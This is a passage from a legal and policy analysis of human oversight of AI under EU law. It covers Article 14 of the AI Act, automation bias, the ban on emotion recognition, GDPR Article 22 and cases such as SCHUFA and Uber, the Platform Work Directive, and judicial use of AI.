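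Corrêa and colleagues make three further criticisms of the Act, the simplest of which concerns review time. Article 14 requires oversight while a system is in use, but neither it nor Article 26 sets a minimum time for reviewing an output. Corrêa and colleagues accept that no single minimum would suit every system, but they think the Act could still have required that overseers have enough time for the system's features.

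This omission is serious because a school that bought the software to save time and money has a reason to keep the checks short. Suppose the teacher needs ten minutes to mark an essay unaided and five to check the software's mark properly. Marking 150 essays unaided would take her twenty-five hours. The software saves half of that if she checks each mark properly, and more than twenty-four hours if she spends twenty seconds on each. The Act doesn't clearly forbid the quicker check. An authority could argue that twenty seconds is not "effective" oversight, or that "necessary support" includes time. Both arguments seem sound, but a school can't tell from the text how much time would be enough.

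Corrêa and colleagues also argue that Article 14 favours technical measures over organisational ones, and that this puts too much of the burden on the overseer, whom they call the weakest link in the chain. This is slightly unfair to the Act as a whole, since it also requires training, authority and support, which are organisational, though it covers them in one sentence and describes the tools in much more detail. Corrêa and colleagues would read the school's freedom to organise its staff as obliging it to define the oversight tasks and test them before assigning anyone. That would be a good rule, but it is a lot to derive from a provision that protects the deployer's freedom. They also suggest written protocols on when the overseer should step in and for how long, which a school could adopt without waiting for a court to settle the point.

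Articles 13 and 14 of the Act are based on the idea that people oversee a system better when they can interpret it. Corrêa and colleagues object that the Act considers only the benefits of explanations, although an explanation can also increase an overseer's trust in a malfunctioning system. Even an accurate explanation can do harm. If the software reports that the pupil's essay has 210 words, wanders off the question and lacks a conclusion, the teacher can confirm this at a glance. She may then feel that she has checked the mark, even though what she needed to know was not in the essay.

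#### Who deals with automation bias

Automation bias is the only psychological bias that the Act names. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, believe that Article 14 is the first rule of EU law to mention a cognitive bias explicitly. They point out that the provider must make overseers aware of the bias, while the deployer controls many of its causes, such as workload and working conditions. For example, a provider can put a warning on the login screen but can't reduce the number of essays a teacher has to review.

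Laux and Ruschemeier fear that providers will treat a notice of this kind as sufficient. They argue that Article 14 requires *effective* oversight, so a measure that changes nothing does not comply. They also argue that the "competence, training and support" in Article 26 should be read together with Article 14, which would oblige deployers to address the causes they control.

Warnings can also make overseers too distrustful. A provider worried about fines might design software that encourages overseers to doubt it, and some would then overrule good outputs. In a school, a teacher who changes accurate marks on a hunch could be unfair to the rest of the class. Laux and Ruschemeier suggest that the Act's focus on automation bias may reflect a preference for human mistakes over decisions that have shifted to machines. That preference is easier to defend for criminal sentences than for essay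 marks.

### Does "competence" include understanding people?

Neither Article 14 nor Article 26 mentions empathy, social skill or experience of dealing with people. So a recruitment firm could assign oversight of its interview software to someone who understands the software thoroughly but has never interviewed anybody.

On a narrow reading, that person qualifies. VDE, a German technology association, takes "competence" in Article 26 to mean competence under Article 4, the Act's rule on AI literacy. Article 4 applies to every AI system, high-risk or not, and has been in force since February 2025. It originally required organisations to take measures to ensure a sufficient level of AI literacy among staff who work with AI. The Digital Omnibus on AI, which also postponed the high-risk rules, weakened this requirement in July 2026. The official text, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's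 *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires organisations to take measures to *support the development* of AI literacy, but not to guarantee any specific level for any individual. The stated reasons were that strict obligations did not suit every organisation and burdened smaller ones.

Article 26 still seems to require more than supporting a teacher's learning, because it calls for overseers who *have* the necessary competence, and the Omnibus did not change that wording. But if VDE's reading is right, the amendment may have weakened Article 26 as well, because a school could claim that such support was enough.

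On a broader reading, "necessary" competence means whatever competence the oversight needs, and oversight is meant to protect people's rights in a particular setting. Corrêa and colleagues argue that overseers need to know about the people the system is used on. Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, suggest that overseers in hiring and credit scoring may need training in ethical and moral reasoning. Even under the weakened Article 4, organisations are to consider the people affected when they plan staff training.

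The broader reading is hard to limit. An authority that fined a school because its overseer lacked empathy would have to define how much empathy was required, and a court might well reply that legislators would have mentioned empathy if they had meant to require it. A more modest version seems defensible, in which whoever oversees a task should be competent at the task itself. The overseer of a grading system should be able to grade, and part of grading well is knowing when to ask a pupil what has happened. Social judgement would then be required through the professional standards that already exist for teachers, judges and personnel managers. This version would rule out the recruitment firm's software expert. It would have less effect on an online platform that suspends tutors with low ratings, because the manager who oversees the suspensions may not belong to a profession with such standards.

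### Dates and penalties

Most of these duties do not apply yet. Under the Omnibus, formally Regulation (EU) 2026/1744, they start on 2 December 2027 for Annex III uses and on 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

The rules apply to high-risk systems already on the market or in service when they start only if the design later changes significantly. The exception is for systems meant for public authorities, whose providers and deployers must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. A private school that installs marking software in November 2027 might therefore never have to assign an overseer under the Act, as long as the design stays much the same. A state school with the same software would have to assign one by August 2030 if it counts as a public authority. Software companies update their products often, so the private school's exemption may not last, but this depends largely on which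 updates count as significant.

Deployers who breach Article 26 face fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, according to the *Deployer handbook* from Standard Intelligence, a compliance vendor. The same ceiling applies to providers who breach Article 14. For small and medium-sized companies the limit is the lower of the two figures, and the Omnibus extends this to somewhat larger firms. Each EU country decides how far its public bodies can be fined, which will matter more than the maximum for many schools. The fines fall on organisations, not the teacher, so the Act itself doesn't make her the scapegoat Elish warned about, although her employer might still blame her.

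Enforcement may also involve two authorities. If a company sells marking software built on its own general-purpose AI model, the Omnibus puts the company under the EU's AI Office, while a national authority remains responsible for the school. If oversight fails because the company designed an interface that hurried the teacher and the school gave her too much work, neither authority will be in charge of the whole problem.

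### Standards, and how to test an overseer

Technical standards should eventually settle some of the questions that the Act leaves open. A provider that follows a harmonised standard, meaning one the EU has requested and published in its Official Journal, is presumed to comply with the requirements it covers. The European Parliament reports that the standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard for the Act, on quality management.

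The oversight standard is still a draft. DIN published it on 7 August 2026 and took comments until 7 October. The draft has clauses on how quickly an overseer must be able to react, on overload, and on testing for automation bias. If these clauses stay in the final version, they would partly address the complaints about time and go further than Article 14, which mentions only awareness of automation bias. But the standard is primarily for organisations that market AI systems or put them into service, so a school may find little in it about staffing. Its only clause specifically on the competence of reviewers is in the part on biometric identification. DIN's *Information technology* (2025) contains an international draft on the same subject, but that draft offers guidance and is not one of the EU's harmonised standards.

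The Commission must also write guidelines, which under the Omnibus have to cover the deployer's duties in Article 26 as well as the provider's in Article 14. They would be a good place to state whether "support" includes time and whether "competence" includes competence at the task.

Even with a standard, someone has to check whether oversight works. Langer and colleagues describe two approaches. In the first, an auditor uses a checklist to check whether there is a stop button and whether the teacher has been told about automation bias. This is cheap, but a school could pass even if nobody there reads the essays. The second is an empirical test, in which overseers work with the system for a while and the tester measures how many bad outputs they catch. This gives much better evidence, but it takes expertise that few schools have, and the results may not carry over to another school. Langer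 and colleagues suggest combining the two, with empirical tests where a checklist leaves doubt. It would make sense for the company to run most of the empirical tests, since it can spread the cost over all its customers.

It is even harder to prove afterwards that automation bias affected a decision. Laux and Ruschemeier explain that one bad decision rarely proves bias, because careful people also make mistakes, so an investigator would need many decisions or an expert's review of the working conditions and time stamps. The investigator also needs to know what the right decision was. In one of their examples, a provider treats hiring software as fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80% of the rate for men. The software selects three out of ten women and four out of ten men, a ratio of 75%. This misses the threshold by a single candidate, so it is not obvious that an overseer who lets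 the result stand has failed.

AESIA proposes a test that avoids part of this problem. The provider adds a "forced error" mode that deliberately produces some wrong outputs, for use only in testing and training. In AESIA's example, software for awarding welfare aid proposes an amount that does not fit a family's income and needs, and the official has to notice and correct it. Because the tester planted the mistake, the tester knows the right answer.

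A school could test its teachers in the same way, using essays that deserve a higher mark than the software gives them. But a teacher could catch every planted error and still approve the bereaved pupil's mark, which is correct, without looking at her record. To test for that, the school would have to plant a case in which the mark is right but the pupil's record contains a reason to talk to her, and see whether the teacher looks at the record before approving the mark.

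## Limits on AI that infers people's emotions

The EU's AI Act bans emotion recognition in education and at work, treats it as high-risk nearly everywhere else, and requires organisations that use it to tell the people concerned. A school in the EU therefore may not use a classroom camera to infer that the bereaved pupil is unhappy. These rules do not require a human to do anything for the pupil, but they affect how much humans have to notice without AI's help.

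### From a face to a label

An emotion recognition system starts with a signal from the body, such as video of a face, the sound of a voice or a heart rate. It extracts measurements, called features, from the signal and matches them to an emotion. In *Emotional engagement and perceived empathy in live vs. automated psychological interviews*, the researchers ran a program called AFFDEX on video from computer cameras. Its features are action units, which are movements of particular facial muscles. Action unit 12, for example, is a pull at the corners of the lips (*More than just smiling*). AFFDEX matches certain combinations of these movements to seven emotions, including joy, sadness and contempt, and scores each emotion from 0 to 100.

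Other systems learn the match from labelled examples. In *Beyond Universality*, Singh, Dandapat and colleagues (2026) trained a neural network to give each five-second clip one of seven labels, using 16 images of the face from the clip. For the clips the researchers had gathered themselves, four trained annotators chose the labels by judging which expression was dominant. The researchers left out clips on which the annotators disagreed.

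Software is fairly good at measuring facial movements. Validation studies cited in *Emotional contagion in dyadic online video conferences* found it reliable enough when compared with trained human coders. Inferring feelings from those movements is the weak point. The researchers in that study used such software but declined to infer from it what their participants felt.

More training data would not necessarily strengthen this inference, because onlookers supply the labels. If the pupil smiles at her teacher to avoid questions, an annotator will probably label the smile "happy", and a model that gives the same label will count as accurate.

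### Accuracy across people and cultures

The 2019 paper *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered*, by the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues, reviewed the research on facial expressions. It found that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a good deal across cultures and situations, and between people in the same situation. The review identified three weaknesses. Reliability is limited because people who feel the same emotion often make different faces. Specificity is lacking because one face can go with several emotions, as when someone scowls in concentration. Generalisability is limited because researchers had not done enough to account for context and culture. The EU's legislators used the same three terms when they explained the ban.

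Newer tests support the concern that these systems generalise poorly. In *Weaknesses of Facial Emotion Recognition Systems*, Jamróz, Wysocka and Garbat (2026) trained three leading models on each of three large collections of photographs, then tested every version on all three. Accuracy usually fell when a model was tested on a collection it had not been trained on, in one case from 76% to 37%. The strongest model's accuracy fell from 92% to 49% in one pairing of training and test collections but rose slightly in another. The models date from 2021 to 2025, and current ones may generalise better.

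Average accuracy also hides poor results on fear, sadness and disgust, the emotions that matter most here, because happy and neutral faces dominate all three collections. On one collection, the strongest model got 73% of the labels right but scored only 0.50 out of 1 on a measure that gives each emotion equal weight.

Faces in ordinary life are harder to read than posed ones. According to *A Review of 25 Spontaneous and Dynamic Facial Expression Databases*, more than 75% of spontaneous expressions of the six basic emotions do not fit the textbook pattern. Software typically classifies 50–70% of spontaneous expressions correctly, while human observers classify 15–65% correctly. The figures come from different studies, so they don't prove that software is better, but they give little reason to think a stranger would read a face more accurately than software.

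*Divergence between facial expressions and self-reported emotions* compares what people said they felt while watching videos with what software measured on their faces. People who reported more joy had more positive expressions. Reports of sadness had no significant correlation with negative expressions in any group, perhaps because the sad expressions were too faint for the software to detect. Such software may well also miss the sadness of a grieving girl who sits quietly through a lesson.

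In a study of culture and expression, Singh and colleagues report that the muscle movements behind expressions differ between African, Caucasian, East Asian and South Asian groups, and they improved recognition by adjusting their model for these differences. But annotators and software had assigned people to groups by appearance, which is a crude guide to culture. Some of the differences may also reflect the sources of the clips, since the African and South Asian ones came from YouTube and the others from an existing collection. Using the group-based adjustment could also cause legal problems, because the AI Act separately bans systems that infer an individual's race from biometric data. Singh and colleagues also offer a single adjustment for everyone, which would avoid that problem.

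Facial expressions can vary with autism as well as culture. *Mismatching Expressions* reports that autistic people's expressions of anger, happiness and sadness can be more or less intense than other people's, depending on the part of the face. Software trained mostly on non-autistic faces might therefore misread an autistic pupil.

### The ban at work and in education

Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act prohibits selling or using AI systems to infer emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. *Recital 44*, in the Act's preamble, cites the weak science and the risk of discrimination that follows from it. It also cites the systems' intrusiveness, combined with the imbalance of power at work and in education. For example, an employee who dislikes being filmed can't easily tell her employer to switch off the camera.

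*In the name of security (against science)* (Caso, 2025) objects that if the scientific basis is so doubtful, a ban in only a few settings is far too narrow. The imbalance of power explains why a shop may analyse its customers' faces but not its cashiers', but not why the ban leaves out police use on suspects, over whom officers have more power than a manager has over a clerk. The European Commission's draft guidelines of May 2026 class police body cameras that detect an "aggressive posture" as high-risk rather than banned. Marda and Jakubowska, of the campaign groups ARTICLE 19 and EDRi, make a similar complaint about emotion recognition at the EU's borders. The objection seems right, because the reasons in the recital support a wider ban than the one legislators passed, although high-risk status does not by itself make a use lawful.

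The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) extend the ban on inferring emotions in work and education to job applicants, volunteers and the self-employed, and to students of any age, online or in person. A school may not require its pupils to use a language app that infers their emotions, though an adult may use the same app at home.

The medical and safety exceptions are narrow. The medical exception covers certified medical devices used for therapy, and the Commission also gives the example of technology that assists autistic employees or students. The safety exception covers only life and health, so an employer could measure the stress of employees who handle dangerous chemicals but could not use the results to judge their work. Neither exception covers general wellbeing, and the Commission rules out systems for detecting burnout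 or depression among staff or students.

This last exclusion is the hardest to accept, because a school that wanted to find depressed pupils would have a good motive. The main argument for the exclusion is that such a system would often be wrong. Suppose that 50 of a school's 1,000 pupils are depressed, and that the system flags 70% of them and 20% of everyone else. After filming all 1,000 pupils, it would find 35 who are depressed, miss 15 and wrongly flag 190. A counsellor with time to see the 225 flagged pupils might do better to invite pupils to talk without filming anyone.

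#### Smiles and tiredness

Under the European Commission's guidelines, inferring from a smile that someone is happy counts as emotion recognition, but detecting the smile alone does not. A broadcaster may therefore count how often its newsreaders smile, but a shop may not use software to infer that a cashier is unhappy from the lack of a smile.

Banning software from inferring emotions but allowing it to measure movements fits the evidence well, since software is better at measuring movements than feelings. The ban does less to address the concern about power, because it allows the surveillance to continue. A manager who receives a daily count of each cashier's smiles can still infer the cashiers' feelings himself, and cashiers who know about the count will feel obliged to smile.

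Tiredness and pain also fall outside the definition, because the Act treats them as physical states. Software is allowed to warn a lorry driver that he is falling asleep. In a classroom, software could lawfully use the same measurements of eyelids and posture to infer that a pupil is tired, but not that she is sad or bored. A company might try to avoid the ban by selling a boredom detector as a fatigue detector. The Commission has ruled out a similar relabelling, saying that calling anger an "angry attitude" makes no difference.

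The ban has applied since February 2025, and breaches can bring fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. But according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, no authority had announced any enforcement of the Act's prohibitions a year after they took effect.

### Customers, crowds and smartwatches

Outside work and education, emotion recognition is generally high-risk under point 1(c) of Annex III. A call centre may not use software to track anger in its agents' voices, except for training that has no effect on their assessment or employment. It may track anger in its customers' voices, but the European Commission would class that system as high-risk.

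One use of emotion recognition that the Commission mentions is deciding when to pass an angry caller to a human agent. A company that built such a system would take on the high-risk duties, including human oversight under Article 14. This system would be harder to oversee than marking software. A teacher can check a mark by reading the essay, but an overseer cannot check from a recording whether the caller really felt angry, so somebody would have to ask the caller.

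The draft also covers smartwatches that infer the wearer's mood from signals such as heart rate, even if only the wearer sees the result. heise online's news report *Brussels Orders Algorithms* predicted that this would cause discussion in the wearables industry. The inference is unreliable, since a heart can race from fear, delight or exertion. But if only the wearer sees the results, she doesn't have to fear an employer using them against her, and she knows better than anyone whether they are right. She has no legal duties as a deployer when she uses the watch privately, so in practice the maker would have to design oversight for her. The danger is that she may trust the watch over her own sense of how she feels.

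#### The duty to inform people

Since 2 August 2026, Article 50(3) has required deployers of an emotion recognition system to tell people clearly that it is operating, no later than their first exposure to it (European Commission, *Article 50*). Systems that the law permits for detecting, preventing or investigating crime are exempt.

Stephenson Harwood's *EU AI Act Update*, a law firm's summary of the Commission's final guidelines on Article 50, gives examples of how to notify people, including a sign where cameras capture faces and a pop-up before a game starts. The duty to notify also covers software that analyses recordings afterwards, according to McCann FitzGerald's *AI Transparency*. A call centre must therefore notify customers even if it analyses their calls only after they end.

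A notice helps only if people can act on it. Someone shopping for insurance can try another company, but a customer who needs her bank to unfreeze her account will probably stay on the line. Article 50(3) doesn't entitle her to refuse the analysis or speak to a human instead, though data protection law also applies and may give her other rights.

### Why typed words are different

The rule that excludes text-only companions from the definition of emotion recognition also applies when the bereaved pupil types "I can't do anything since Mum died" into a chatbot. Biometric data describes a person's physical, physiological or behavioural characteristics, so it includes her typing rhythm but not the content of her message. Her school's software may therefore respond to what she writes but may not infer distress from how hesitantly she types.

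There are good reasons to leave text out of the ban. People choose their words to communicate, whereas their faces and voices can reveal things they meant to keep private. Barrett and colleagues' doubts concern facial movements, and a sentence about a mother's death is much better evidence of grief than a frown. A ban that covered text would also be almost impossible to apply to language models, which must infer something about a user's feelings to reply sensibly. Taken literally, it would stop a school's homework chatbot from detecting that a pupil had written about suicide.

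The case against exempting text from limits on emotion inference is strongest at work. An employer could run software over staff messages to find out who is resentful or close to resigning. Employees have no more power to refuse this than to refuse a camera, and if text is better evidence of what they feel, the software is more intrusive than a camera. A call centre could probably also transcribe its agents' calls and analyse only the words, which would defeat much of the purpose of protecting their voices. Other rules would still apply, since software that evaluates workers is often classed as high-risk, and EU law on platform work separately bars platforms from processing data on workers' emotional states.

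The line makes sense for a chatbot that someone has chosen to confide in. For employers, it would be better to base the ban on what the software infers and about whom, regardless of the signal it uses. Legislators could then prohibit the secret analysis of staff messages and still let a chatbot respond to distress. A law can be based on the setting rather than the type of sensor, as in Illinois, which bars AI from detecting emotions in therapy.

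### Who does the noticing

At work and in education, the ban in effect leaves it to humans to read emotions from faces and voices. A school could not make a banned camera lawful by having a counsellor review its alerts, because Article 5(1)(f) has no exception for human review. But unlike a law that reserves therapy for therapists, the ban doesn't require anyone to do the task, so a school doesn't break it if nobody looks at the pupil.

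Under the ban, a school can still learn that a pupil is unhappy if a person notices or if she tells someone. Software can help her do so, for instance through a weekly questionnaire or a chatbot, and it can still detect that her marks are falling. The ban is therefore a reason to involve humans mainly when people are unlikely to say how they feel, as with a pupil who writes "fine" on every questionnaire or an employee who doesn't want his manager to know that his wife has died.

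A teacher may be no better than an emotion-recognition system at classifying a single expression, and both can misread a pupil who is autistic or comes from another culture. The teacher's advantage is that she may remember what the pupil was like earlier in the school year, and can ask the pupil what is wrong.

Under Article 5(1)(f) of the EU AI Act, AI software that interviews job applicants must not infer from a shaking voice that an applicant is nervous. The company therefore needs a person in the interview who can notice and give the applicant a moment, or at least an easy way for applicants to say they are nervous. The article requires neither, so a nervous applicant who keeps quiet could go through the whole interview without anyone making allowance for it.

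## The right to a decision or a reply from a human

The AI Act's oversight duties fall on the company that sells marking software and the school that uses it, even if the pupil being marked does not know about them. Other laws give a right to human intervention to the person affected, such as a pupil, a driver or a bank customer. The company's duties under Article 14 start before it sells the software, while a right to human intervention usually starts after a decision has gone against someone and she asks for a person to look at it. The organisation must then have someone examine her case. The AI Act also gives a right to people affected by some high-risk systems, but only to an explanation of the system's part in the decision.

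Such a right suits the pupil in one way, because it concerns her essay, not the software's performance across a whole school. But she has to know about it and be willing to use it. Nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could ask for a human when an automated system decides about them, according to survey research described in PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026). The pupil, who is fifteen and grieving, is unlikely to be better informed.

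### What Article 22 forbids

The most general of these rights is in Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main law on personal data. It covers decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. A dismissal or a refused benefit clearly qualifies. A final grade that keeps a pupil out of university probably does too, but the mark for a single essay probably doesn't.

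An organisation may leave such a decision to software in three situations: a contract with the person makes it necessary, EU or national law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. If the organisation relies on contract or consent, the person has at least the right to obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. If it relies on a law, that law must contain suitable safeguards, but Article 22 doesn't list them. According to the GDPR's preamble, these safeguards should include human intervention, and such decisions should not concern a child, but the preamble has no binding force of its own. A state school would most likely rely on a law, so what the pupil could demand might vary by country.

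Lawyers have disagreed about whether Article 22 is a right or a ban, a dispute that *Article 22 GDPR on Automated Individual Decision-Making* (Thouvenin, Früh and Henseler, 2022) examines in detail. If it is a right, software may decide about a person until that person objects. If it is a ban, the organisation has to involve a human from the start, even for a pupil who never complains. EU regulators read it as a ban, and the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) took the same view in 2023 when it called credit scoring an automated decision "prohibited in principle". This reading helps the people least likely to speak up. It also means Article 22 combines two forms of oversight. A human takes part in every significant decision by default, and steps in on request where an exception applies.

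### How much the human has to do

The ban covers only decisions based *solely* on automated processing, so a company might try to avoid it by having an employee click "confirm". Regulators have tried to prevent this by requiring more than a token gesture. In *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, the Spanish data protection authority (AEPD) follows joint European guidelines under which the human must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data.

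*Meaningful Human Intervention* (2025), from the Dutch authority, Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, goes into more detail. It was first published as a draft, which PPC Land reports called for assessors who can overrule the algorithm and do so when the case warrants it. In the final version, assessors must also consider all relevant factors beyond the algorithm's inputs, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Dutch Data Protection Authority released whitepaper on meaningful human intervention*. This could help the bereaved pupil a good deal, because rereading the essay would not be enough. Her teacher would have to look at the girl's earlier marks or ask her what has happened. However, the guidance applies only to decisions with significant effects, and it is one regulator's advice on how to comply.

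#### When a score is already a decision

The leading judgment on Article 22 is the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called SCHUFA after the German credit agency involved. SCHUFA gave a lender negative information about a woman known as OQ, and the lender refused her a loan. When she asked about her data, SCHUFA told her the score and described its method in broad terms, but withheld the individual factors and their weights as trade secrets. It argued that it only supplied information and that its customers made the decisions. The German court that referred the case pointed out that, if this were right, SCHUFA would owe OQ no further explanation because it had made no decision, and the lender could not give her one because it didn't know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

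The CJEU closed the gap by treating the score itself as the automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In a later case, about a customer refused a mobile phone contract after a credit check, the court held in 2025 that people can demand an intelligible explanation of how the software used their data to reach the result.

SCHUFA concerned two separate companies, but the same reasoning might apply within a school whose teachers confirm nearly every mark the software proposes. It is hard to say how much reliance would be too much. Verfassungsblog (2023) points out that the CJEU worked from the German court's description, in which a poor score almost always led to a refusal. But frequent agreement is ambiguous evidence, because careful teachers will also agree with good software most of the time. To distinguish careful teachers from careless ones, a court has to find out what they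 did before they agreed.

#### The deactivated drivers

Two Dutch courts disagreed about whether Uber's decisions to deactivate drivers' accounts were solely automated. Several drivers in Britain and Portugal had lost their accounts after the company accused them of fraud. Uber said that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, and that staff in Krakow investigated before anybody lost an account. In 2021 the Amsterdam District Court accepted that two employees had to agree on each deactivation, so the decisions were not solely automated. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal reached the opposite conclusion, finding that the human role was not much more than "a purely symbolic act". Uber had not shown what qualifications the staff had or that they had any real influence on the outcome, and the drivers had had no chance to give the staff their side in person.

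The appeal ruling is useful because its test is what the humans involved could find out, not just how many there were. If a driver's phone loses its signal on a mountain road, his journeys may look invented. He could explain this in a minute, but only if somebody asked him. The ruling also requires the company to show what its staff did, which seems right, since a driver in Lisbon can't find out how an office in Krakow works.

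A later case was simpler because there was no human involvement to assess. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, about 1.9% of its worldwide turnover in 2025. Between 2018 and 2022, the company's software had suspended drivers for suspected fraud or low customer ratings, and permanently removed those whose ratings stayed low. CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026) describes a "complete absence of human intervention". "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being," said Monique Verdier, the authority's deputy chair. Uber has stopped the practice and appealed, and no court has given a final ruling, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*.

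The fine shows that Article 22 can be enforced, but that enforcement can be slow. The French regulator received the complaint, made on behalf of 171 French drivers, in 2020. A driver who lost his account in 2018 waited eight years for an authority to penalise the company. The fine doesn't compensate him for lost income, so he would have to bring his own claim to recover it.

### Loosening the rule

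The UK's Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR. Since the change took effect in February 2026, organisations may generally let software make significant decisions alone. They must tell the person about the decision, let them make representations, and give them a way to obtain human intervention and contest the result. Tighter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health data.

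The ICO, the UK regulator, distinguishes "human involvement" from "human intervention" in *What are the ADM safeguards?*. Involvement is what people do while the organisation is reaching a decision, and intervention is a later review, at the person's request, that could change the result. The Act largely stops guaranteeing involvement but still guarantees intervention. A review a week later may well be enough for a wrong mark on a school essay, but it is worse for a driver who has rent to pay that week.

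In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening the EU's own Article 22, in a part of its Digital Omnibus package separate from the changes to the AI Act. According to PPC Land, the text would turn the right into a list of conditions under which software may decide, and would let software decide alone even if a human could have done so. A company could therefore meet the contract exception's requirement that automation be *necessary* even if its staff could easily make the decision.

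EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, objected that the proposal abandons a prohibition that has limited exceptions. EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) welcomed a compromise text from the Council of the EU, where the member states negotiate, that appeared to drop the change. The Council agreed its full position on the data protection package on 21 October 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). Members of the European Parliament have tabled more than 1,000 amendments to the package's rules on data protection and privacy, which noyb analyses in its *Ranking* (2026). The Council and the Parliament still have to agree on a common text, and the existing Article 22 applies until they do.

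### A human must close the account

In law, platform workers have the strictest protection. The Platform Work Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2831, covers people who get work through apps, and its rules on algorithms protect the self-employed as well as employees. Under Article 10, only a human may decide to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account, or make any other equally harmful decision. Unlike the GDPR, the directive has no exception for decisions that are necessary for a contract or based on the worker's consent.

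This rule reserves only the decision itself for a human. Software may still collect the ratings, calculate the score and recommend that the account be closed, so a platform could hire people to agree with it. The directive tries to prevent that by requiring platforms to have enough staff to oversee their systems, with the competence, training and authority to override them. It also protects those staff from dismissal or discipline for overriding the systems. Article 14 of the AI Act gives overseers no such protection. This protection could matter more than another training course, because an employee who reinstates too many drivers may worry about her own job.

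The directive also goes further than Article 22 in protecting workers after a decision. The platform must give a worker who loses his account written reasons by the day the decision takes effect. He can discuss the "facts, circumstances and reasons" with a contact person at the platform and ask for a review, to which the platform must reply in writing within two weeks. If the decision infringed his rights, the platform must correct it or, where that is no longer possible, compensate him.

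A courier's rating might fall because he turned down forty deliveries in the week after his wife died. The GDPR might entitle him to a review of the rating. The directive entitles him to talk to a person who must be able to discuss his circumstances as well as his rating. That person may not feel anything for him, but he can at least explain what happened.

The directive also forbids platforms from using automated monitoring or decision-making systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. Unlike the AI Act's ban on emotion recognition at work, this ban isn't limited to biometric data, so it also covers typed messages. As a side effect, only a human whom the courier has told about his grief can make allowance for it, because the platform's software may not process that information.

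Platforms may often deactivate workers by mistake. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes a Human Rights Watch survey of platform workers in Texas. Nearly a third said that an algorithm had deactivated them at least once, and nearly half of those workers were later cleared of wrongdoing. The figures are self-reported and come from outside the EU, so they are only a rough guide to what European reviewers would find.

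Most European workers can't yet use the new rights. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, and Stawiska (2026), in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*, reports that all but four missed that deadline. The four appear to be Italy, Estonia, Slovakia and Lithuania, the countries listed with Haász (2026), in *Csak négy ország tett eleget határidőre az ételfutárok, taxisok és csomagszállítók védelmét*. Eight countries, including Germany and Denmark, had not published a draft by the day before the deadline, according to Simet and Bacciarelli. A worker generally can't enforce a directive against a private company until his country passes a law to implement it. For now, a courier in Berlin has to rely mainly on the GDPR and existing German law.

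### Reaching a person at the bank

Directive (EU) 2023/2673 covers financial services sold at a distance, such as loans, insurance and pensions bought online. If the firm uses an online tool such as a chatbot or automated adviser, the customer can ask for a human before signing the contract, even if no decision has been made about them. National laws had to apply this rule from 19 June 2026. The human must use the language of the firm's pre-contract information, so a bank that gives this information in Polish can't offer help only in English.

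The right is meant to give customers an explanation. A widow choosing between two pensions may not understand the chatbot's answers, or may not know what to ask, and a good adviser would notice that she is confused. But the directive doesn't require the employee to be patient or kind, and it sets no maximum waiting time. A firm whose call centre takes fifty minutes to answer could still comply, although a regulator might well object.

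After signing a contract, a customer has this right only "in justified cases". A customer whose bank has frozen her account already has a contract, so she would have to argue that her case is justified. It very probably is if she can't buy food, but she may be able to make that argument only to the chatbot. The rule would work better if customers could normally reach a human after signing too, except for trivial questions. The likely objection is cost, since far more people contact a bank about existing accounts than about opening new ones.

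The Consumer Credit Directive, Directive (EU) 2023/2225, gives borrowers a stronger right, which national laws had to apply from 20 November 2026. If a lender's check on a borrower involves automated processing, the borrower can obtain an explanation, give her point of view and ask for a review. She doesn't have to show that software decided alone, so she avoids the argument about symbolic human involvement that took the Uber drivers years to win. Someone in OQ's position could ask the lender itself to reconsider and could explain, for example, that she missed two payments while she was in hospital.

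### Judges

Recital 61 of the AI Act allows AI to support judges but not to replace them, and states that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". Like the passage on children in the GDPR, it is part of a preamble, so a defendant can't rely on it alone. For police and criminal courts, a binding EU directive on data protection in law enforcement forbids solely automated decisions that seriously harm a person, unless a law authorises them and provides at least a right to human intervention. The directive would not rule out a law that let a machine sentence defendants with an appeal to a judge, but the right to a fair trial probably would.

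Courts elsewhere have adopted firmer wording. In December 2022 China's Supreme People's Court issued an opinion barring AI from deciding cases in place of a judge, however advanced the technology becomes. Judges may use AI output only for reference and remain responsible for the judgment. Users can also withdraw from a court's AI services at any time. In India, the High Court of Kerala adopted a policy in July 2025 that forbids the state's district judges to use AI to reach findings or decide what to order.

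These rules keep the decision with a human but don't explain how to tell whether a human has made it. Colombia's Constitutional Court had to answer that question in 2024, after a judge in Cartagena used ChatGPT while handling a claim that an autistic child should not have to pay fees for his treatment. The judge ruled for the child and included the chatbot's answers in his judgment. The Constitutional Court found no breach of due process, because he had made his decision and worked out his reasons before he consulted the chatbot. It stressed that AI cannot replace a judge's own reasoning, and asked for guidelines on the use of AI.

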